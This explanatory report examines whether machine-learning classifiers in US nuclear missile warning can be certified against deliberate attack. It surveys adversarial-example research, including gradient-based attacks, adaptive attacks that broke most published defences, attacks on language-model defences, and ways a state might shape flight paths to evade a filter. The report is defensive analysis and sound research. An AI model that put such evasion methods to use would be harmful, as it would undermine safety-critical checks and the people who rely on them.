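# Whether machine learning in nuclear warning can be assured against deliberate attack

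## How missile warning works and where machine learning enters it

A nuclear-armed state's missile warning system detects ballistic missile launches, estimates where the missiles are going, and reports both to national leaders while they can still act. It consists of satellites, radars, the ground computers that process their data, and the people who read the results. A false alarm could start the war that the system is meant to deter, and a missed attack could destroy the forces needed to retaliate.

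Since at least 2022 the US military has been working to add machine learning to the processing stage. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Someone who studies such software can often construct an input that makes it give the wrong answer. This weakness is well documented, and a nuclear adversary has strong reasons to exploit it. How much it matters depends on where the software sits in the chain from detecting a rocket plume to warning the president, how many minutes remain for a decision, and what else could catch the software's errors.

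### From a launch to the president

The American warning chain has the fullest public description, and the simplest case to follow through it is an intercontinental missile launched from a land silo. The missile's engines emit a plume of hot gas, and the orbiting infrared sensors of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat almost at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists six SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit and four sensors in highly elliptical orbits, two of them in reserve. A geosynchronous satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it can watch the same region continuously. The older Defense Support Program satellites, which began flying in 1970, no longer back up SBIRS. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two went to a graveyard orbit in September 2026.

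*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a warning travels from the satellites to the president. Ground stations process the satellite data and send the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation; US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders a first statement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. If confidence is high, if other intelligence supports the warning, or if the country is already in a crisis, the president may hear of the launch within minutes. Usually, increasingly senior officials join a telephone conference before it reaches the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip most of these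 steps.

Radar detects a missile later. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect objects out to about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

A missile's whole flight lasts half an hour at most, according to The Japan Times (2017). The newspaper also carried an estimate by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that a president would have no more than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle puts it at under ten. The Pentagon could transmit a president's order in about a minute, and land-based missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, could leave their silos as little as two minutes after receiving it.

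Submarines reduce the warning time because they can fire from much closer than a silo on another continent. A warhead travelling 2,000 kilometres along the path that requires the least energy takes roughly 12 minutes, so detecting the launch, assessing it and deciding how to respond could take the entire flight.

This haste is due to an option called launch under attack, in which a country fires its own missiles after a warning but before most of the incoming warheads land. The Congressional Research Service traces it to Cold War doctrine, which held that the United States had to be able to retaliate even against a huge Soviet strike with little notice. A president can also wait until the warheads land before responding, but as long as launching before they land is an option, the quality of the warning in the first ten or fifteen minutes matters greatly.

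### Two kinds of sensor

The main protection against a mistaken warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming the warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives radar and infrared satellites as the standard pair and identifies Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment as the system that compares them. The Missile Warning Center (2022) is responsible for part of that system, and its American and Canadian staff keep watch around the clock inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

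A calculation with invented numbers shows the appeal of requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose an infrared satellite falsely indicates an attack on one occasion in a thousand, and a radar does the same. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, they will agree on a false attack only once in a million occasions. Requiring agreement also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor misses a real attack one time in a hundred, the two together will miss it about twice in a hundred (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). The one-in-a-million figure depends on the failures being unrelated, which is a fair assumption for a glint of sunlight that can mislead an infrared sensor but doesn't affect a radar, and a poor one when an adversary sets out to deceive both.

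How strictly the United States applies the practice is unclear. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president might hear of a launch from satellite data and intelligence alone, and might order a response before the radars have provided any data. Both accounts could be right if the formal alert waits for the second sensor but the telephone calls do not. The operating procedures are secret, so a safety argument should not rely on the stricter account. For about the first ten minutes of an intercontinental attack, infrared data may be the only sensor data available, and the best-documented machine learning project works with that data.

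### The false-track filter

Infrared satellites detect many hot things that are not missiles. When processing software follows one as a possible missile, it creates a false track. There are more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force account. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman has been building a remedy for SBIRS called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The project won an internal Space Force competition in 2022 and had a budget of $5.4 million.

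The software is a classifier, a program that uses measurements of something to assign it to one of a fixed set of categories. Here the categories are real and false, and the measurements are dozens of features of a track, such as its motion, speed and altitude. Classifiers commonly use a function *s* to turn the measurements *x* into a score, say between 0 and 1, for how much the track resembles a missile. The program then labels the track real if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a chosen threshold. Training adjusts *s* until the labels match those on past examples, in this case logs from real operations. Raising the threshold removes more false tracks but increases the risk of labeling real ones false.

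Northrop's software should cut false tracks by 80%, from 1,200 per real launch to 240. At the reported ratio, a month of 6,500 events includes five or six real launches. The software would reduce that month's load to about 1,300 tracks, or from roughly 217 a day to 43, which would save the people on shift a lot of work. But only 1 in 241 of the remaining tracks would be real, up from 1 in 1,201, so more than 99% would still be false.

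The 80% figure comes from a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks. According to Sodders, the method discarded no real event. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, only about 83 of those tracks were real. Zero misses in 83 is encouraging but weak evidence, even about ordinary launches. None of the 83 was a nuclear attack, and nobody had designed any of them to evade the filter, which did not yet exist.

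John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when the classifier labels a track false, the software marks it as doubtful but still shows it to an operator, who makes the decision. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators", which sounds as if such tracks are removed, but Stengel's account is later and more specific, so it is the better guide to the design. A filter that hides nothing saves labour only if operators spend less time on the tracks it marks, and that would help an attacker who could get a real missile marked as doubtful.

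No public source confirms that the software entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it by the end of March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also said operational use would start in 2025. Even in November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* described it only as having been under development in 2024, so it is best treated as a design with published performance claims.

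### Learning elsewhere in the chain

The evidence for machine learning in live American warning is firmer for FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which Space Operations Command says will serve both SBIRS and the satellites that are to replace it. On 23 September 2025, a Space Force warning squadron at Buckley, Colorado, accepted new data-processing software as part of FORGE. The command's announcement does not mention machine learning, but the software's developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack". SciTec credited the new processing as a whole with making the system sensitive enough to detect stealthier missiles sooner and track them for longer.

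A vendor's press release is weak evidence about performance but good evidence that some functions depend on a learned model, though the phrase does not reveal which ones. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so gains of the kind SciTec describes may well increase the need for filters. SciTec also promised continuous updates to the operational system, so any test or proof applies to a version that may soon be replaced. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, described the same delivery in some detail without mentioning Northrop's filter, so the FORGE delivery does not show what happened to that software either.

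A year later the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, sought a more ambitious system. It issued a solicitation for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software to fuse satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. Responses were due on 24 September 2026. The software should produce results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It should issue alerts, each with a confidence score, that can be used where an analyst makes every decision, where a person supervises and can step in, or where the workflow is fully automated. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discussed the request in the context of the shortage of missile interceptors, and the software's main use may be conventional missile defence.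 The solicitation does not tie the software to nuclear warning in particular.

Even so, the synthesis engine would have a different role from Northrop's filter, which sorts tracks that other software has already found. The engine would raise alerts itself. It would also take in both radar and infrared data, and if one model weighs them together, a single well-chosen deception might distort the combined result in a way that would be harder if each were assessed separately. The Defense Innovation Unit's list of desired attributes covers known software vulnerabilities, degraded data and documentation of the training data, but not resistance to inputs chosen to deceive.

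At a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants reported that the United States already uses rule-based AI, an older form of automation in which people write the rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. They knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where learned models should be added. Outside researchers mostly have to work without real warning data. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a system that pairs a classifier with a false-data filter, much as a warning centre might, but its developers trained it on synthetic satellite data and tried it with six Space Force operators.

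The public record on other nuclear states is thin and covers organisation more than software. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as a vast Cold War inheritance like the American one, with hundreds of linked parts under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, which they think makes it easier to adopt new technology quickly. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised systems under collective leadership. These descriptions do not establish whether any of these countries uses a learned model to help read its warning data. Four of the five major nuclear powers have endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, but that commitment does not rule out a classifier further down the chain.

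### What an attacker would want

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses so that a model will give a wrong answer. To attack a warning classifier, the attacker shapes something physical, such as a plume, a flight path or a source of heat on the ground, and the sensor turns it into data that becomes the classifier's input.

Whether an attack is feasible depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. For Northrop's filter, a cautious threat model would start with a state that has read the trade press. This attacker knows that the filter exists and that it uses speed, shape and altitude. It can vary how its own missiles fly and stage misleading events, but it cannot edit the satellite's data. The threat model must also spell out the assumptions that nobody has corrupted the training examples or broken into the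 software, because the assessment depends heavily on them.

An attacker could have either of two aims, and they call for different defences. A state about to strike wants operators to dismiss a real attack. Its missiles would have to produce tracks that score below the threshold, and since missiles of one type fly much alike, a trick that works for one could work for a hundred. If the operators ignore the marked tracks only until the radars pick up the missiles, the attacker has still gained about ten minutes, roughly all the time a president would have had to decide.

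An attacker might instead want a warning system to report a false attack. A third party might do this to make two nuclear powers fight, or an adversary might do it to produce so many alarms that operators stop trusting them. Northrop's filter gives such an attacker fewer opportunities because it can only downgrade tracks that already exist. A staged event that passes the filter would have reached the operator without it, but it now appears on a shorter list, and its place there implies that it is credible. Dual phenomenology helps more against a false attack than a concealed one because the attacker would also have to fool the radars, unless leaders act before the radars report. Software that raises its own alerts, as the synthesis engine would, could either miss a real attack or report a false one, and any alert threshold that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely.

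## Why deliberate attack cannot be certified as a failure rate

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim. The claim must be explicit about what it covers, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007). Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that confidence also needs evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They study AI agents, but the point also applies to track classifiers, which are a different technology. A test shows how one version of the software behaved under certain conditions, and someone must still explain why it should behave the same way in service.

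Safety engineers often state a claim as a maximum failure rate. For example, they might claim that Northrop's false-track filter marks no more than one real missile in a million as doubtful. Testing can support such claims about accidental failure, up to a point, but not about deliberate attack, because a failure rate describes inputs that nobody chose.

### The one-in-a-billion standards

The best-known numerical standard comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may be enough to cause it.

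The limit of one failure per billion flight hours came from airliner accident rates in the 1970s. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, airliners then had roughly four accidents per million hours, and regulators attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They set a goal of less than one such accident per 10 million hours and divided it among an assumed 100 failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the resulting rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a given catastrophic failure over 30 years.

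The United States has similar limits for accidental nuclear detonation. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set them in 1968, and Weaver reproduces the text in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as a crash or fire. Walske also required that the probability of a nuclear detonation be below one in a million if the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point.

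Neither standard governs warning software, but they show what engineers ask for when a failure would be catastrophic. Neither is a precedent for certifying resistance to an attacker, because both leave out attack. The FAA expects designers to allow for external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Walske's main limits cover malfunctions "in the absence of any input except for specified signals", so they don't cover adversarial examples, which are inputs.

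### How much testing a rate requires

Suppose that software fails on each trial with a fixed probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still plausible after *n* clean trials. The bound is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials it is one in a thousand, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion clean trials.

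If Northrop's proof-of-concept study contained about 83 real events and the filter missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.5%, or one real launch in 28. A bound of one in a thousand would require 3,000 real events, which would take 46 years to collect at five or six a month. A bound of one in a billion would require three billion events and take 46 million years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion watches software run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t*₀ hours. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore watch a billion hours first, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who starts out confident needs less testing, but then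 most of the final confidence comes from the starting opinion. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the average wait to 114 years. For expensive fault-tolerant systems, they thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

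Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later one tends to take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Extrapolating from one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need 340,000 years to find the last fault that kept the program from meeting the target. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would restart the count of failure-free trials after each fix. The tester would also restart it whenever a developer retrains a classifier.

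A track classifier benefits from an exception Butler and Finelli noted for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but run quickly in a test. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 16 months. Northrop's filter would receive about nine potential missile events an hour, and an ordinary computer could plausibly classify thousands of synthetic ones a second, so three billion trials may well be feasible.

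The simulator then becomes the difficulty. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had eased the statistical limit, and that doubts about the test equipment and how to judge each answer now mattered more. For missile warning, the simulated tracks would have to match what a satellite would detect, even for missiles that no satellite has yet observed. Even a very large simulation can leave failures undiscovered. In neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, a directed search immediately found failures that simulations had missed.

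There is no universal limit on what testing can show. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Reliability requirements have nonetheless risen, from at most one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to at most one in a billion for the equivalent system in the later UK EPR reactor design.

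### What changes when someone chooses the input

An attacker creates a further problem, which would remain even if a defender could run three billion perfectly realistic trials. The argument has four premises:

1. A failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the software. Let *E* be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let *D* be its operating profile, meaning the probability with which each input turns up in service. The failure rate is the total probability of *E* under *D*. If *D* changes, the rate changes too, even though the software is the same. Someone who can choose the inputs replaces *D* with a profile concentrated on *E*.

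2. The 3/*n* calculation requires independent trials, and attacks are not independent. Suppose a filter misses one real missile in a thousand at random. The chance of its missing all of a salvo of 100 is 10⁻³⁰⁰. But if an attacker finds a flight path that the filter labels false, and all 100 missiles fly it, the chance of missing the whole salvo is close to the chance of missing one.

3. Risk calculations multiply a failure rate by the time at risk, as if failures paid no attention to the calendar. Most random errors would fall on days when they hardly matter. An attacker can save a working trick for the day of a strike, so years of clean operation are just what a defender would see whether or not an adversary has one.

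4. The attacker can find at least one input in *E* that serves its purpose, and can make the sensor produce it.

If all four hold, a measured failure rate puts no limit on the probability of failure under attack. A defender can reasonably dispute whether a given adversary could find and produce such an input, but that depends on what the adversary knows and on the physics of missiles and sensors. The failure rate gives no information about either.

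A classifier that is wrong on one input in a billion, measured over ordinary traffic, would make a mistake about once in 13,000 years at 6,500 events a month. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and a computer that can try a million ordinary-looking inputs a second should find an error by random guessing in about 17 minutes. If the attacker can also see the score *s(x)*, adjusting an input step by step to lower the score may be much faster.

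The example does favour the attacker. A state might have to work from an imitation of the classifier, which could have different errors. Many errors would be useless to a state trying to hide a missile, such as labelling a sun glint as one. And even if the state found a string of numbers that the software misclassified, it would still be hard to make a missile fly in a way that produced them. These obstacles could defeat an attack, but each needs its own evidence.

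After *n* clean trials, the true failure rate could still be at the 95% bound of 3/*n*, in which case another *n* trials would produce three failures on average. So a defender who has run three billion clean trials cannot rule out that an attacker who runs as many, searching no more cleverly, will find an error. Some errors may also contribute little or nothing to the failure rate. For example, a flight path that no missile has flown has almost no weight in an operating profile built from past launches, so tests drawn from that profile will almost never include it, but an attacker would have an obvious reason to try it.

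Nuclear weapon design illustrates the difference between preventing accidents and preventing deliberate acts. Weaver describes the strong link, a switch that passes arming signals only after it receives a complex pattern that a fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to generate. That improbability protects against accidents, but it would not stop a person who had the pattern and a means of sending it. The weapon does not store the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it.

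Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to build a measure of security that accounts for the attacker. They replaced time with effort, so a system might have a mean effort to the next breach, or a probability of resisting an attack of a given size. Effort includes money, skill and whatever the attacker learns offline or by practising on a different system. This is closer to what a warning centre needs to know, but estimating it requires a supply of observed breaches, and a nuclear warning system that had produced enough of them would already have failed. The researchers advised starting with systems of modest security because only those would provide enough data.

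### Why copies do not help

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts and multiplying their failure probabilities, as in the earlier example of a satellite and a radar. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts, makes this calculation invalid.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs came down by parachute. According to Weaver, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented detonation. Multiplying four separate failure probabilities would have given a misleadingly small number, because the calculation would have left out the possibility that a crash could affect several mechanisms at once.

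Identical copies of a classifier compute the same function, so for any input they are all right or all wrong. Running a second copy on another computer protects against a broken computer but not against an adversarial example. If one copy is wrong on one input in a thousand, both are wrong on those same inputs.

Separately written programs do better, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that vote, each wrong once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more are wrong together about three times in a trillion executions, which at one execution a second gives roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failure per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each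 and found that coincident errors were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give one reason why different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. The same should apply to two classifiers trained on the same launch logs, since an unusual trajectory missing from the logs is unfamiliar to both. An attacker can search specifically for inputs that fool both classifiers.

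A defender also cannot easily test whether versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident errors occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident errors, even though they occur a thousand times more often than independence would imply.

The FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. Under that rule, if one flight path can fool two classifiers, their errors would count as a single failure. Infrared satellites and radars are more plausibly independent because they respond to different physical effects. But showing that they are independent against an attacker requires evidence of how hard it is to deceive both at once, and their separate false-alarm rates provide little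 of that evidence.

Diversity can still help when designers aim it at particular threats. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend making each layer of defence strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This can make joint failure rarer than it would be among independent layers, but designers need to know something about the attacks in advance.

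### What the objections rescue

Littlewood and Strigini's 2004 paper also contains the best case for applying probability to deliberate attack. Probability can express the defender's uncertainty about an attack, even though the attacker may know exactly what is coming. On this view a probability is a strength of belief, so it makes sense even for an event that will happen only once. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, likewise expect expert judgement to remain part of any dependability claim, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

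Analysts can use subjective probabilities to compare two designs, find the assumption on which a conclusion depends most, and open their reasoning to criticism, but not to certify a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini say that for one-off attacks by hostile governments, statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible". An analyst could defend a judgement that a rival state has a 5% chance of fooling a filter. To defend a figure of one in a billion, the analyst would need to be almost certain about the abilities of a secret foreign programme, which clean test results could not provide.

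A randomised defence gives an attack a real probability of success, because the defender makes a random draw that the attacker cannot influence. Suppose a warning centre keeps ten different classifiers and draws one at random for each track, after the attacker has committed to a flight path. If no flight path fools more than three of the ten, an attempt succeeds with a probability of at most 0.3. With a fresh draw for each missile, the chance of hiding an entire salvo of 100 would be at most 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². Randomisation gives less protection against an attacker who needs only one success. Someone staging false launches, with a 0.3 chance each time, would have a 97% chance of getting at least one past the classifiers in ten attempts.

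All of these numbers assume that no flight path fools more than three of the ten classifiers. Tests on typical flight paths cannot establish this, because the assumption is about the worst path, and if one path fools all ten, drawing a classifier at random gives no protection. To reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a single attempt, the defender would have to show that no input fools more than a billionth of the classifiers in the draw. Randomisation therefore gives a genuine failure probability only if the defender already has a guarantee covering every input the attacker might use.

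A third objection is that safety engineers have long approved complex software without measuring its failure rate. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets applicants rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting reliability because their results do not deserve confidence. Nuclear weapon engineers faced the same difficulty. Weaver recounts that too few weapons had been in accidents for meaningful statistics, and that there were too many possible accidents to test. Sandia's engineers responded with designs whose behaviour they could predict, such as components that melt and disable the weapon before a fire can breach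 its safety barriers.

Confidence in a system is possible without a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that good development practice and proofs are evidence that faults are absent, which is a different claim from failures being rare. A claim that faults are absent can hold under attack, because if no input in a stated set makes the classifier err, it doesn't matter who picks an input from that set or when.

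This approach is hard to apply to a learned classifier for two reasons. Development assurance checks software against written requirements, but developers use machine learning largely because nobody can write down everything that separates a missile's track from a false one. The weapon designers also had a safe state to aim for, a bomb that cannot detonate, whereas a warning system can cause harm whether or not it raises an alarm. A claim that errors are absent would therefore have to be limited to a much narrower set of inputs than everything the sensor might detect, and its value would depend on how many of the attacker's options fall inside that set.

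## Empirical robustness and the record of broken defences

A developer who cannot prove that a model makes no errors on a set of inputs can search the set for errors and report the results. The usual measure is empirical robustness, the model's accuracy under the best attacks tried so far, which does not guarantee its accuracy under untried attacks. Many published defences against adversarial examples rest on this kind of evidence, and most of them failed when outside researchers retested them with better attacks.

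### How an attacker searches for errors

Testers usually limit the attacker to a norm-bounded perturbation, a change to an input that stays under a set size by a fixed mathematical measure. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The standard limit lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, and viewers often don't notice a change this small.

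Developers train a model to minimise its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for errors by changing the input to increase the loss. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The attacker then takes a step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times. Ordinary models have almost no resistance to this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes for comparison an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack.

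A careful tester runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if all of them fail. If one attack fools a model on 300 of 1,000 images and another fools it on 150 more, its robust accuracy is at most 55%. Further attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, so it is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. A defender needs a lower limit, but even 3,000 failed attacks don't limit how often a better one could succeed. Random failures are easier to bound, because 3,000 random trials without a failure put an upper limit on their rate.

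A defence can also block an attacker's search for errors without removing any of them. If the developer rounds every input coarsely before classifying it, tiny changes usually have no effect, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for the errors in another way. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and constrained only by the threat model. A state that wanted to evade Northrop's false-track filter would likewise plan its attack after the filter was built.

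### What happened to 34 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The defences' developers claimed robustness even against an attacker with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. The researchers got around this by replacing the component that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over a defence's random choices. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

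One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. A warning system that chose at random among classifiers would run the same risk of being defeated by a stronger attack than its developers had tested.

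The share of defences that their developers had tested against an adaptive attack then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose 13 defences from three major conferences to represent a range of ideas, and circumvented all 13, even though almost all the developers had run their own adaptive tests. Most of the defences added no robustness. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only known techniques. Some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without considering what would beat their own. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive testing, though AI systems that design attacks may make it possible.

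Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences meant to stop hostile users or documents from making a language model misbehave. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including some that screened inputs for signs of attack, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. The developers had typically tested their defences with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a generic search that used little computing power. Only 2% of the attacks on such a list got past one defence, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

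A language model is very different from a track classifier, so those percentages do not carry over to missile warning. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is more relevant, because it arose from how developers tested their defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

Together, the three studies covered 34 defences and broke 32 of them, fully or in part. These defences were not a random sample, and researchers who try and fail to break a defence have less to publish. But the defences had passed peer review or become well known, and their developers had built them specifically to resist attack. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes most defences as responses to particular attacks, which can be defeated by an attack the developers did not consider.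 Proofs of robustness are an attempt to end this cycle of new defences and new attacks.

### What adversarial training achieves

The two defences that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training chooses the model's internal numbers, *θ*, to minimise the average loss *L* on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

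min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change and *S* is the set of permitted changes. At each training step, the developer searches for the *δ* that does the most harm (the max), then adjusts *θ* to reduce that harm (the min). This is the same kind of search an attacker uses, so it finds a harmful change but not always the worst one. With a typical ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

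Robust accuracy is modest, but the results have held up under stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% on CIFAR-10 for the best-known method of 2018, and the same method scores 44.04% on RobustBench, which uses stronger attacks. The top model on the leaderboard, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, now scores 73.71%. On a harder task with 100 classes, the best RobustBench score is 42.66%.

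Progress has been slow since then. The leaderboard had no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel (2026) analysed it in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*. Another 2024 method, MeanSparse, added a processing step to Bartoldson's model and seemed to improve on it, scoring 75.28% in the standard test. An adaptive attack then reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. Bunzel still used the higher figure and named MeanSparse the most robust model. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress as slow even on "toy" problems like this one and attributes that partly to weak evaluation.

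A robust accuracy of 73.71% means an attacker can fool the model on about a quarter of the test images. An attacker who can choose which input to alter may do much better. Suppose a track classifier resisted attack on 73.71% of flight paths, and a state could choose among ten paths on which the classifier's failures were independent. The chance that the classifier would resist attack on all ten is 0.7371¹⁰, or about 5%. The percentage for missile tracks cannot be inferred from CIFAR-10, but a similar average would offer little protection.

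Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. The leaderboard's top model gets 93.68%, so its error rate is more than 12 times as high. Part of that difference comes from the design of the models, but the robust models were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than undefended models of the same or similar design. A warning centre would have to accept more errors in everyday use to have fewer when someone attacks the model, and some of the everyday errors might be real launches marked as doubtful.

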